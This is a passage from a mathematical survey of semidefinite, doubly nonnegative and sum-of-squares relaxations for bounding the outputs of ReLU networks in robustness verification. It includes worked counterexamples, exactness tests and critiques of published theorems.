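### A claimed theorem for ellipsoidal inputs

In the April 2025 version of their paper, Azuma and colleagues also state that the bound is exact for networks with one hidden layer whenever the input set is an ellipsoid (Theorem 5.6). A network with two inputs and six hidden neurons is a counterexample to this theorem.

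Let x range over the unit disc, and let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the unit vectors at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. The pre-activations are wₖ·x and −wₖ·x for k = 1, 2, 3, and the output is the sum of the six ReLUs. Each pair of neurons adds up to an absolute value, so the network computes

|w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x|.

For each x, this is the dot product of x with one of the vectors ±w₁ ± w₂ ± w₃. The longest of these, such as w₁ + w₂ − w₃ = (2, 0), have length 2, so the true maximum is 2, which the network reaches at x = (1, 0). The triangle relaxation gives 3, because at x = 0 it allows each of the six neurons an output of ½.

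In the Shor relaxation, let p⃗ₖ be the lifted vector for wₖ·x. As in the example with |x|, each pair of neurons contributes at most |p⃗ₖ|. Every x satisfies

(w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² + (w₃·x)² = (3/2)|x|²,

and the same identity holds for the entries of V:

|p⃗₁|² + |p⃗₂|² + |p⃗₃|² = (3/2)(V[x₁x₁] + V[x₂x₂]) ≤ 3/2.

Three numbers whose squares add up to at most 3/2 sum to at most 3/√2 ≈ 2.121. Equality holds only if all three lengths are 1/√2, which requires V[x₁x₁] = V[x₂x₂] = ½ and V[x₁x₂] = 0. These values are feasible, with x⃗₁ and x⃗₂ both at height 0, so the Shor bound is exactly 3/√2. At the optimum, x⃗₁ and x⃗₂ are perpendicular and of equal length, so they cannot both lie on the line through e, and therefore no optimal matrix has rank one.

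DeepSDP gives the same number. With the multiplier √2 for each of the six equations zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) = 0 and 3√2/4 for the disc, the certificate is the identity

3/√2 − Σzᵢ = (3√2/4)(1 − |x|²) − √2 Σ zᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ) + √2 Σ (zᵢ − sᵢ/2 − √2/4)².

Adding coupling constraints or the activation limits 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 does not help, because the optimal V already satisfies them.

The error in the proof is in Lemma 5.5. The lemma varies the input vectors but holds two coefficients, m and M, fixed, although both depend on those vectors. The six-neuron network shows how a step of this kind can go wrong. The relaxation maximises |p⃗₁| + |p⃗₂| + |p⃗₃|. Write each length as |p⃗ₖ|²/|p⃗ₖ| and freeze the denominators at their optimal value, 1/√2. The objective becomes

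√2(|p⃗₁|² + |p⃗₂|² + |p⃗₃|²),

and the rank-one solution for x = (1, 0) now also has the value 3/√2. With the true objective its value is only 2.

Complexity theory gives a second reason to doubt any theorem this general. We can build a network from any graph, with one input for each edge and two neurons for each vertex. The weight vector wᵢ of vertex i has one entry per edge, which is 1 or −1 if the edge ends at i and 0 otherwise. The two ends of each edge get opposite signs. The two neurons for vertex i have pre-activations wᵢ·x and −wᵢ·x, and the network again adds up all the neurons' outputs.

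On the unit ball, the maximum output is the length of the longest vector of the form ±w₁ ± … ± wₙ. Each choice of signs divides the vertices into two groups. The vector's coordinate for an edge is ±2 if the edge connects the two groups and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 2√C, where C is the largest number of edges between the two groups over all choices of signs.

Computing C is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. If the bound were exact for every such network, one semidefinite program would solve this problem in polynomial time, and rounding errors would not matter because C is a whole number. The theorem would therefore imply P = NP. The six-neuron network is the case of a triangle, with all weights divided by √2. At most two of a triangle's three edges can run between the groups, which gives 2√2/√2 = 2.

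For networks built from such pairs of neurons, the bound on the unit ball is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the true maximum. To see this, let x be normally distributed with mean zero and the optimal entries V[xⱼxₖ] as its covariances. The average of |wₖ·x| is then √(2/π)·|p⃗ₖ|, so the average output is √(2/π) times the Shor bound. The output at x is at most |x| times the true maximum, and the average of |x| is at most 1, so the average output is at most the true maximum.

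The abstract on Azuma and colleagues' preprint page still lists the ellipsoid result and has no correction notice. The abstract of *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* credits them with the results for one neuron and for neurons without shared inputs, but does not mention the ellipsoid result.

A narrower theorem may still hold. For example, the bound is exact when maximising the sum of zᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) for i = 1, …, n, with x in the unit ball. Each zᵢ is at most |x⃗ᵢ|, and the squares of these lengths add up to at most 1, so the bound is √n. The network reaches this value when all inputs equal 1/√n.

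### The smallest perturbation that reaches a target

Zhang had earlier studied exactness for a different problem. Zhang fixes a target ẑ for the activations and looks for the input closest to a given x̂ that brings them within a distance ρ of ẑ, rather than fixing the input set and maximising the output. A lower bound on the distance from x̂ to this input gives a radius around x̂ within which no input brings the activations that close to ẑ. In the usual adversarial problem, the target is a half-space instead of a ball, which is the limiting case as the ball's radius grows and its centre moves further away.

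For one neuron, the problem is to minimise |x − x̂| subject to |max(0, x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ. In the relaxation, the sphere that has x⃗ as a diameter must reach into the ball of radius ρ around ẑ·e. If ẑ > ρ, this requires

|ẑ·e − x⃗/2| − |x⃗/2| ≤ ρ.

The vectors that satisfy this inequality fill a region whose boundary is one sheet of a hyperboloid, with its tip on the line through e. The relaxation finds the point of this region closest to x̂·e. If x̂·e is near the tip, the closest point is the tip, and the bound is exact. If x̂·e is farther away, the closest point is on the side of the hyperboloid, and the solution tilts away from e.

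Zhang computes where the change happens. The bound is exact if ρ ≥ |ẑ| or if

ρ < ẑ/(1 − min(0, x̂/ẑ)).

For ẑ = 1, the relaxation is therefore loose only when x̂ is negative and ρ is between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1. For example, if x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.8, the nearest input that reaches the target is 0.2, at a distance of 1.2, but the relaxation returns √1.08 ≈ 1.04.

The theorem for one hidden layer concerns the activations max(0, Wx). The relaxation is exact if the activations at x̂ are already within ρ of the target, in which case the distance is zero. It is also exact if

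ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and every coordinate of Wx̂ − ẑ is smaller in size than ẑ_min²/(2ρκ),

where ẑ_min is the smallest coordinate of ẑ and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞. Here ‖·‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The constant κ is 1 if the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors and grows as they come closer to being linearly dependent. The layer cannot have more neurons than inputs, because WWᵀ would then not be invertible.

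These conditions cover only problems that are already easy. They make every coordinate of the target larger than ρ, so every neuron must be active at any input that reaches the target. One can then replace max(0, Wx) by Wx, which leaves the convex problem of finding the point closest to x̂ with |Wx − ẑ| ≤ ρ. The theorem shows that the relaxation is exact for such problems, but it does not apply to targets for which the active neurons are not known in advance.

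With a second layer, the relaxation can be loose even in these easy cases. Zhang's example is the doubled ReLU from before, max(0, max(0, x)). For x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.4, the nearest input that reaches the target is 0.6, at a distance of 1.6. The relaxation gives this distance when there is only one neuron.

For a given first output vector z⃗₁, the minimum distance from x⃗ to −e is |z⃗₁| + cos θ, where θ is the angle between z⃗₁ and e. With one neuron, z⃗₁ must lie in the ball of radius 0.4 around e, and 0.6·e minimises this distance. With two neurons, only the sphere above z⃗₁ must reach that ball, so z⃗₁ can lie anywhere in a region bounded by a hyperboloid. This region contains a vector of length 0.92 with cos θ = 0.52, which lowers the bound to about 1.43. For this x̂ and ẑ, the same calculation gives a loose bound for every ρ between 0 and 1.

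Zhang tested the prediction on two trained classifiers of handwritten digits. One had three layers of 50 neurons and used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The other was a convolutional network that used the full images. For every number of layers and every radius, Zhang solved 1,000 instances, each with one image as x̂ and the activations of another image as ẑ. Zhang counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

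On the convolutional network, the success rate reached 100% for the first layer alone and was 0% for two or more layers. For a single layer, failures were most common at intermediate values of ρ, as expected from the theorem.

The theorem does not explain why the relaxation succeeded so often on single layers. Its second condition requires WWᵀ to be invertible, which is impossible when a layer has more neurons than inputs. The small network's first layer has 50 neurons and 49 inputs, and the convolutional layer also has more neurons than inputs.

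The 0% figure for two or more layers is slightly uncertain. On the convolutional network, Zhang used a local search over matrices of rank at most two because a general solver would have been too slow. If this search finds a rank-one solution that satisfies the local optimality conditions, the solution is also globally optimal. If it finds none, the relaxation may be loose or the search may have stopped at a local optimum. Zhang reports that the search consistently succeeded when the relaxation was tight, but has no proof that it always does.

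Zhang also approximated the usual half-space target by balls of increasing radius ρ, on a network with one layer of 50 neurons. The bound matched the distance of the recovered input for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and for ρ above 60, and was loose in between. Even there, the input read from V[x] changed the network's classification, so it was a valid attack, though not necessarily the smallest one.

### Testing a solved program

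The proven cases cover few trained networks, but one can also test for exactness after solving a particular program. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, do this for networks with one hidden layer. They bound the largest distance between f(x) and f(x₀) for inputs x within a distance ε of x₀. Their program follows the DeepSDP pattern but uses a larger set of quadratic constraints. An interior-point solver returns both the lifted matrix and the multipliers, so the test needs no second optimisation. If the matrix has rank one, the bound is exact and the entries V[xⱼ] form a worst-case input.

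The first example had three inputs, six ReLUs and random weights. For ε = 0.1, the bound was 0.1088 and the matrix had rank one up to rounding. The recovered input was 0.1000 from x₀ and changed the output by 0.1088, which confirmed the result independently of the relaxation.

The second example was a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 ReLUs, again with ε = 0.1. Only 26 of the neurons could switch on or off within this distance of the chosen image, a handwritten 2. After removing the others, Ebihara and colleagues solved the program in 2,289 seconds and again found a rank-one matrix. The bound was 0.1416, and the recovered image changed the output by the same amount. An output change below 0.1485 cannot alter the classification of this image, so the bound also proved that no perturbation within ε does. The perturbations were small, however, at most about 1% of the image's length of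 9.97.

The rank test seems to work with DeepSDP's own constraints, although Ebihara and colleagues remark that it is not available there. Any rank-one V that satisfies the basic Shor constraints comes from a run of the network, which is all the test requires. Their remark is right about the O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers from control theory, another family of constraints in their comparison. That family lacks the inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, so a rank-one solution could have z = min(0, s) instead of z = ReLU(s).

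For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) measures how far a higher-rank matrix is from rank one. Its "rank-1 gap" is a nonnegative number that is zero for every rank-one matrix. The paper derives an upper bound on this number and shows that dividing the input set into equal parts minimises it. But a matrix of higher rank does not prove that the SDP bound is loose, as the example with |x| showed.

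A direct check for exactness works for an optimal matrix of any rank. If the input set is a box or an ellipsoid, it contains the point with coordinates V[xⱼ], so the network's output at that point is a lower bound on the true worst case. If this equals the relaxation's bound, both are exact. Otherwise the true value lies between them. For the neuron with an input between −5 and 1, the optimal matrix has V[x] = 1/4, which gives a lower bound of 1/4 and an upper bound of 9/8. Gradient ascent from x = 1/4 leads to x = 1 and raises the lower bound to 1, the true maximum.

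## Adding products of constraints

For the neuron y = max(0, x) with an input between −5 and 1, gradient ascent raised the lower bound to the true maximum, 1, but the upper bound stayed at 9/8. One more quadratic constraint closes the gap. Both y ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 hold for every allowed input, so their product is also nonnegative:

y(1 − x) ≥ 0.

This follows from facts already in the program, but the S-procedure can only add up its constraints, not multiply them. With the product included, the identity

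1 − y = (1 − y)² + y(1 − x) + y(x − y)

proves y ≤ 1, because the last term is zero.

The product has degree two, like the other constraints, so the matrices keep their size. DeepSDP gets one more multiplier and the Shor relaxation one more linear inequality, V[y(1 − x)] ≥ 0. The rank-two matrix with the value 9/8 violates it. That matrix is a mixture of the points (2, 2) and (−2, 0), over which y(1 − x) averages −9/8. For any interval with an upper limit u > 0, the same argument gives

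u(u − y) = (u − y)² + y(u − x) + y(x − y),

so the bound is exact however far the interval extends to the left.

For a single neuron, the product is the earlier activation limit in another form, since y² = xy turns y(1 − x) into y(1 − y). With two neurons, products can do more. The example with s₁ = x₁ + x₂, s₂ = x₁ − x₂ and inputs between −1 and 1 has eight linear inequalities, four for the inputs and two for each neuron. Let rᵢ = zᵢ − sᵢ, which is nonnegative and equals max(0, −sᵢ). With t = z₁ + z₂, the identity

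√10 − 1 − t = r₁(1 + x₂) + r₂(1 − x₂) + ¼√10(1 − x₁²) + (7√10/20 − 1)(1 − x₂²) − ½√10(z₁r₁ + z₂r₂) + R,

where R is the sum of squares

¼√10(t − x₁ − 4/√10)² + ¼√10(z₁ − z₂ − (1 + 2/√10)x₂)²,

lowers the bound from 2.41 to √10 − 1 ≈ 2.16. The true maximum is 2. Adding the products of all other pairs of the eight inequalities does not lower the bound further.

### The coupling constraint as a sum of two products

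DeepSDP's coupling constraint contains products of this kind. The proof of its validity used the ReLU equations to reduce its left side to zᵢrⱼ + zⱼrᵢ. These equations also hold in the Shor relaxation, so coupling requires only that

V[zᵢrⱼ] + V[zⱼrᵢ] ≥ 0.

A relaxation that requires V[zᵢrⱼ] ≥ 0 and V[zⱼrᵢ] ≥ 0 separately is at least as tight as DeepSDP with every pair coupled.

Brown and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent because either zᵢ or rᵢ is zero in each neuron. This holds for a single run of the network, but not for a lifted matrix, which describes an average. For example, the values V[z₁r₂] = 1 and V[z₂r₁] = −½ satisfy the coupling constraint but violate one of the separate product constraints. The program they attribute to DeepSDP is therefore stricter than DeepSDP in this respect.

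Separate products do not always tighten the bound. In the six-neuron example on the unit disc, the optimal matrix already satisfies all of them, so the bound stays at 3/√2 ≈ 2.121.

The number of products grows quickly. The digit classifier with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons has 2,268 linear inequalities, so there are about 2.6 million pairs to multiply.

### An exact program that nobody can solve efficiently

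To find out how much products could achieve in principle, Brown and colleagues started from a convex program whose optimum is always the true worst case. They split every input and every pre-activation into a positive and a negative part, both nonnegative. For a neuron these parts are z and r. Each inequality that describes the input set becomes an equation with a nonnegative slack variable, so x ≤ 1 becomes x + σ = 1 with σ ≥ 0. All unknowns are then nonnegative, and the lifted matrix V has a row for each of them and one for the constant 1. The program imposes

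- every linear equation a·y = b, in the form V[a·y] = b, where y contains all the unknowns,
- the square of each such equation, V[(a·y)²] = b²,
- V[zr] = 0 for every pair of positive and negative parts, and
- complete positivity, which means that V is a sum of matrices wwᵀ whose vectors w have no negative entries.

Brown and colleagues derive exactness from a 2009 theorem by Burer, but there is also a short direct proof. Because V is completely positive, it is a weighted average of matrices that come from nonnegative points y. Over these points, a·y averages b and its square averages b², so its variance is zero and every point satisfies a·y = b. The products zr are nonnegative and average zero, so each is zero. Every point is therefore a run of the network on an allowed input, and an average over such runs cannot exceed the true maximum.

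The argument requires a bounded input set. Otherwise V could also contain terms wwᵀ where w has a zero in the entry for the constant 1, and these terms do not correspond to any input.

In the one-neuron example, complete positivity rules out the mixture of (2, 2) and (−2, 0), because the slack 1 − x is −1 at (2, 2) and no entry may be negative.

The program is linear apart from the complete positivity condition, so all the difficulty of verification comes from that condition. Even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The dual condition is copositivity, which is co-NP-complete to test. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use copositivity to describe every valid quadratic constraint for ReLU. They replace a copositive matrix with the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries.

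### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

The same replacement makes the exact program tractable. A matrix is doubly nonnegative if it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix is doubly nonnegative, so requiring only double nonnegativity gives a relaxation that a semidefinite solver can handle. Doubly nonnegative matrices with at most four rows are also completely positive, but larger ones may average over points with negative entries.

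Brown and colleagues prove that this relaxation already contains the product of any two of its linear inequalities. The product of two inequalities is the product of their slack variables, which is an entry of V and therefore nonnegative, so adding more pairwise products does not tighten the relaxation. Tightening it further with products requires ones of higher degree, which need a larger matrix.

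The known relaxations differ in which products they require to be nonnegative.

| Relaxation | Products required to be nonnegative |
|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | the two limits of each input and of each bounded activation |
| Batten and colleagues | the same, plus the triangle's upper edge as a linear constraint |
| DeepSDP with full coupling | the two limits of each input (for a polytope, all pairs of faces), and the sum zᵢrⱼ + zⱼrᵢ for each pair of neurons |
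| Doubly nonnegative | all pairs |
| Completely positive | all pairs, and V must be an average over nonnegative points |

The older relaxations don't need the squared network equations that Brown and colleagues also list as missing from them. In the original programs, r has no rows of its own and stands for z − s, so the equation and its square hold automatically. Brown and colleagues give r separate rows but keep only the unsquared equation, which weakens the program. In the two-neuron example, their version of Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation allows values arbitrarily close to 4, the interval bound, while the original gives 2.41.

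In one of their experiments, on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the full doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact. Removing the squared network equations produced relative errors between 63 and 40,000, and removing the nonnegativity of V produced errors between 243 and 51,000. The errors from the first removal do not apply to programs that substitute z − s for r. The second removal also deletes the product of each input's two limits, so V[xx] is no longer bounded. So neither result measures how much the extra products would add to DeepSDP.

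The products y(1 − x) and r₁(1 + x₂) lowered the bounds above because they combine different inequalities. Ma and Sojoudi had concluded that product constraints only add computing time, but their proof covers only the product of rᵢ with itself, where V[rᵢ²] ≥ 0 already follows from V ⪰ 0.

Even adding all the products does not guarantee an exact bound. Suppose we replace the unit disc in the six-neuron example with a regular 12-sided polygon drawn around it. The true maximum is then at most 2.08, but the optimal matrix for the disc remains feasible, so the doubly nonnegative bound is still at least 2.12.

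### Solving it with a matrix of rank two

The matrix V in the doubly nonnegative relaxation has roughly twice as many rows as the matrix in the Shor relaxation, and an inequality for every entry. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) avoids working with the full matrix by writing V = YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. The number of unknowns then grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square, and V ⪰ 0 holds automatically. The entries of Y can have either sign, but those of YYᵀ must be nonnegative.

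The new problem is nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. In a maximisation, this would give a value below the relaxation's true bound, and such a value proves nothing about the network. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for dual multipliers that prove the solution globally optimal. These multipliers must fit the solution found and make a certain matrix positive semidefinite.

For the Shor relaxation, earlier work found the multipliers by solving a system of linear equations, because under mild conditions only one set of multipliers fits a given solution. In the doubly nonnegative relaxation, many entries of V are zero, so many sets fit. The solver may return a set that fails the test even though another would pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all the sets for the one that makes the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as large as possible. If this eigenvalue is nonnegative,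 the solution is globally optimal.

They first tested the method on random networks with Brown and colleagues' layer sizes and both inputs between −1 and 0.1. The rank-two solution matched the exact mixed-integer result in 95% of cases, and the search certified all of these. They then varied the width and depth, testing 100 networks of each size. Depending on the size, 84% to 100% of the solutions were certified global optima. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, so nearly all the failures came from the local search. In 0.075% of cases, the bound was exact but the search for multipliers ran out of time.

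A separate test measured speed on networks with k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons and k outputs. The rank-two method's running time grew much more slowly than that of the direct semidefinite solver, which ran out of memory at k = 11. But all the weights were 1 and the input set was a single point, so the test provides little evidence about harder problems. It also left out the search for multipliers, which is a semidefinite program as large as the original. Until a faster search exists, the rank-two method saves time only on finding a candidate bound. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is exact as often on larger, trained networks.

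### Adding only some of the products

An option that takes less computation is to add only some products to an ordinary semidefinite relaxation. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio did this in 2022, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, for the layer-based relaxation of Batten and colleagues. That relaxation replaces the large matrix V with a smaller matrix for each pair of consecutive layers and requires the matrices to agree where they overlap. Without the triangle constraints, this replacement does not change the bound. But the smaller matrices have no entries for products of neurons in non-consecutive layers, so they cannot include those products or DeepSDP's coupling across those layers.

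Lan and colleagues multiply the limits of each neuron by the limits of each neuron or input in the layer before. If the lower limit of y is 0 and the upper limit of x is 1, one of these products is y(1 − x) ≥ 0. Two consecutive layers of 100 neurons have 30,000 such constraints. The algorithm therefore starts with a fraction of them, choosing those that correspond to the largest weights for each neuron. If the resulting bound does not prove the property, the algorithm adds more constraints and solves again. Extra constraints can only shrink the feasible set, so the bound never gets worse. On random networks with 4 to 10 hidden layers, the first 20% of the constraints gave most of the improvement.

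Lan and colleagues leave out the products rᵢrⱼ because they say the semidefinite condition implies them. As in Ma and Sojoudi's proof, it does so only for i = j. At the Shor optimum of the two-neuron example, V[r₁r₂] is (1 − √2)/2 ≈ −0.21, so including this product would have lowered the bound. The products that Lan and colleagues use all hold at that optimum, so their relaxation still gives the bound of 2.41.

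The selected products still helped on trained networks. For a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, they raised the number of images proved robust from 60 to 82 out of 100 when interval arithmetic supplied the activation limits, and from 75 to 90 with tighter limits. An attack succeeded on nine of the 100 images, so at most 91 could be proved robust. With interval limits, the average solver time rose from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds per image.

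### Branch-and-bound on the semidefinite relaxation

Any remaining gap can be reduced by splitting the problem into cases. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023), choose the cases from the eigenvectors of the ReLU equation z(z − s) = 0. If w is the neuron's weight vector, the quadratic part of this equation has one positive eigenvalue and one negative eigenvalue, −q, where

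q = (√(1 + |w|²) − 1)/2.

All its other eigenvalues are zero. Let τ be the linear combination of z and the previous layer's activations given by the unit eigenvector for −q. Lan and colleagues show that the relaxation is exact if, for every neuron, τ has zero variance in the optimal matrix, that is, if V[τ²] = V[τ]². Variance along the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue doesn't prevent exactness. The test involves only one direction per neuron, regardless of how many weights the neuron has.

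Zero variance is not a convex condition, so they replace it with another product of two limits. If τ lies between a and b, then

(τ − a)(b − τ) ≥ 0.

In the relaxation, this limits the variance of τ to at most (b − a)²/4. The algorithm solves the relaxation, finds the neuron with the largest variance (weighted by q), cuts its interval in half, and solves one program for each half. In a maximisation, the larger of the two bounds is valid for the whole problem. The algorithm keeps splitting the case with the worst bound until it proves the property or reaches a set limit. Ma and Sojoudi had earlier divided ranges similarly, in directions taken from the eigenvectors of the difference between the lifted matrix and a rank-one matrix.

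Lan and colleagues state that the bound can, in principle, converge to the true worst case, and in this sense call the method complete. Their theorem proves only that the bound always lies between the starting relaxation's value and the true one. The variance limit supplies the missing step. Since V[z(z − s)] = 0, the average activations satisfy

V[z](V[z] − V[s]) ≤ q(b − a)²/4.

Therefore, V[z] exceeds max(0, V[s]) by at most ½√q(b − a). Halving the interval halves this error, so the average activations approach those of a real run of the network as all the intervals shrink.

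This convergence can be very slow. Halving the intervals of n neurons k times each can produce 2ᵏⁿ semidefinite programs. By contrast, a search that fixes each neuron as active or inactive ends after at most 2ⁿ cases, and each case is only a linear program. If the true worst case lies on the boundary of the safe set, the bounds may approach it forever without proving the property.

The published experiments barely test this limit. On the same digit classifier with five hidden layers, the method raised the number of images proved robust from 75 to 80. The average solver time rose only from 1,034 to 1,379 seconds, which suggests that most images needed few splits or none. The 2022 product constraints had raised the number from 75 to 90, though the two experiments computed their activation limits with different tools.

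## Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies

Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies tighten the relaxation further by using polynomials of higher degree. They treat verification as polynomial optimisation (maximising a polynomial subject to polynomial equations and inequalities) and replace it with a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs, the first of which is the Shor relaxation. Lasserre introduced this sequence in 2001.

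### Multipliers that vary from point to point

Take again the neuron y = max(0, x) with x between −5 and 1. In DeepSDP, the multiplier γ of the interval constraint is a number. Raising it helped at the point (2, 2) but hurt at (−2, 0), so the best bound was 9/8 instead of 1. A polynomial multiplier avoids this conflict, because it can be large at one point and zero at the other. With γ = y²/6, the identity

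1 − y = (1 − y)² + (1 − y)²·y + y²(1 − y)²/6 + (y²/6)(x + 5)(1 − x) − (y(x + y + 4)/6)·y(y − x)

holds for all real x and y. For an allowed input and its true output, the last term is zero and the others are nonnegative, so y ≤ 1. The proof uses only DeepSDP's basic constraints. The inequality y ≥ 0 has the multiplier (1 − y)², and the ReLU equation has a polynomial multiplier, which may take either sign.

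### Moment matrices and localising matrices

Let w = (w₁, …, wₙ) contain all inputs and activations of a network. We extend the notation V[q] to polynomials q of higher degree, with one unknown number for each monomial. The moment matrix of order k has a row and a column for every monomial of degree at most k. Its entry in row a and column b is V[ab]. For one input x and one neuron with activation y, the rows at order two correspond to 1, x, y, x², xy and y².

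Each inequality q ≥ 0 has a localising matrix, whose entries are V[abq]. If q has degree one or two, a and b range over the monomials of degree at most k − 1. The relaxation of order k maximises V[cᵀf] subject to four conditions:

- V[1] = 1.
- The moment matrix is positive semidefinite.
- The localising matrix of every inequality is positive semidefinite.
- V[ph] = 0 for every equation h = 0 of degree one or two and every monomial p of degree at most 2k − 2.

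As in the Shor relaxation, every run of the network satisfies these conditions, so the maximum is an upper bound on the true worst case. For a run, the moment matrix is mmᵀ, where m lists the values of the monomials. Each localising matrix is a nonnegative number times a matrix of the same form.

The two semidefinite conditions require V[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most k, and V[p²q] ≥ 0 for every p of degree at most k − 1. At order one, p is a constant in the second condition, so each localising matrix is the single number V[q] and the program is the Shor relaxation. The constraint q ≥ 0 then has to hold only on average. At order two, it also has to hold when the average is weighted by the square of any linear polynomial.

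This excludes the mixture that gave the Shor bound of 9/8, which puts weight 9/16 on (2, 2) and 7/16 on (−2, 0). The mixture's average of (x + 5)(1 − x) is zero, but when the expression is multiplied by y², only (2, 2) contributes, and the average is (9/16)·4·(−7) = −15.75.

### Sum-of-squares certificates

The dual of the order-k relaxation looks for the smallest d with an identity of the form

d − cᵀf = σ₀ + Σ σᵢqᵢ + Σ pⱼhⱼ,

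where the qᵢ are the inequality constraints and the hⱼ the equations. Each σ is a sum of squares of polynomials, and each pⱼ is an arbitrary polynomial. No term on the right may have degree above 2k. As in the one-neuron example, such an identity proves cᵀf ≤ d.

Finding such an identity is a semidefinite program. A polynomial of degree 2k is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀGm for some matrix G ⪰ 0, where m again lists the monomials of degree at most k. Comparing coefficients in the identity then gives linear equations in the entries of the unknown matrices.

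At order one, the σᵢ and pⱼ are constants, and σ₀ is a sum of squares of degree two. A DeepSDP certificate is such an identity with G = −½M, where the σᵢ are the nonnegative multipliers γᵢ, νᵢ and ηᵢ, and the pⱼ are the free multipliers, up to sign. The two order-one programs have equal values, as shown earlier.

Requiring a sum of squares excludes no valid proofs at order one, because every nonnegative quadratic polynomial is a sum of squares, but it can exclude some in higher degrees. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, mention the Motzkin polynomial x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which is never negative but is not a sum of squares.

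### Putinar's theorem and its boundedness condition

Putinar proved in 1993 that if the constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition, every polynomial that is strictly positive on the allowed set has a certificate of the form above for some k. The condition requires that R − |w|² also have a certificate of this form for some number R, which implies that the set is bounded.

Inequalities can describe a bounded set without satisfying the Archimedean condition. For example, x ≥ ½, y ≥ ½ and xy ≤ 1 describe a bounded set, but R − x² − y² never equals a sum σ₀ + σ₁(x − ½) + σ₂(y − ½) + σ₃(1 − xy) in which each σᵢ is a sum of squares. The leading terms of the four parts cannot cancel, because no two have the same combination of odd and even powers of x and y. The leading term of R − x² − y² has even powers of both variables and a negative coefficient. Only σ₀ can supply a leading term with such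 powers, and its coefficient is positive.

The standard remedy is to add the inequality R − |w|² ≥ 0 to the problem, with R large enough that it excludes nothing. DeepSDP's constraints do not need this addition. In the one-neuron example,

51 − x² − y² = 3(x + 5)(1 − x) − 2y(y − x) + (y − x)² + (x + 6)²,

which is already a certificate of order one. The same works for every ReLU network whose input set is a box or an ellipsoid. The strictly feasible multipliers constructed earlier, applied with c = 0, leave a positive definite quadratic function, and subtracting a small multiple of |w|² from it still leaves a sum of squares.

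Newton and Papachristodoulou start from a related theorem, the Positivstellensatz, which needs no boundedness condition. It also allows products of the constraints, such as q₁q₂, with sums of squares as multipliers. Their printed statement omits these products, which makes it false in general. For example, the inequalities x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and −xy − 1 ≥ 0 have no common solution, but proving this requires the product xy. The omission is harmless for networks because the constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition.

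### What convergence promises

If the true maximum of cᵀf is strictly below a threshold d, then d − cᵀf is positive on the allowed set, so by Putinar's theorem a certificate of some finite order proves the specification. The bounds never get worse as the order increases, because every certificate of order k is also a certificate of order k + 1.

The theorem does not, however, give the required order in advance, and the next order may not improve the bound. It also requires strict positivity, which fails when the true maximum equals the threshold. The bounds may then approach the threshold without ever reaching it. *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) cites a result by Nie that convergence is generically finite, meaning finite for almost all choices of the polynomials' coefficients. ReLU constraints have many coefficients fixed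 at zero, so the result does not automatically cover them.

No fixed order k can be exact for all ReLU networks unless P = NP. For each fixed k, the size of the program grows polynomially with the network, so an exact program could be used to solve the maximum-cut problem efficiently, through the same construction that was used to refute the claimed theorem for ellipsoids.

After solving a program, one can test whether its order was high enough by checking for *flat truncation*, a rank condition on the moment matrix. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that the relaxation is exact if this condition holds. In the simplest case with quadratic constraints, the moment matrix of order k must have the same rank as its block of order k − 1. The solution is then an average of worst-case runs, and the number of runs equals the rank. This test can succeed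 where the rank-one test fails. For the function |x| between −1 and 1, an equal mixture of the two optimal inputs gives a moment matrix with rank two at both orders, so the test shows that the relaxation is exact.

### The cost of each order

With n variables, the moment matrix of order k has (n + k)!/(n! k!) rows. For 100 variables the sizes are:

| Order | Rows of the moment matrix | Distinct entries |
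|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 |
| 3 | 176,851 | 1,705,904,746 |

Each distinct entry of the order-one moment matrix corresponds to a monomial, and the order-two matrix has one row for each of these monomials. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, the order-two matrix has 644,680 rows. Storing this matrix alone in double precision would take about 3.3 terabytes.

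### Cliques taken from the layers

Most pairs of variables in a deep network never occur in the same constraint, because the basic ReLU constraints of a layer involve only that layer and the one before. Sparse versions of the hierarchy therefore group the variables into overlapping cliques and use a separate, smaller moment matrix for each. Every constraint and every term of the objective must fit within a single clique. Convergence also requires an ordering of the cliques in which the overlap of each clique with all earlier ones lies inside a single earlier clique. Pairs of consecutive layers satisfy this condition, because each new pair shares exactly one layer with its predecessor.

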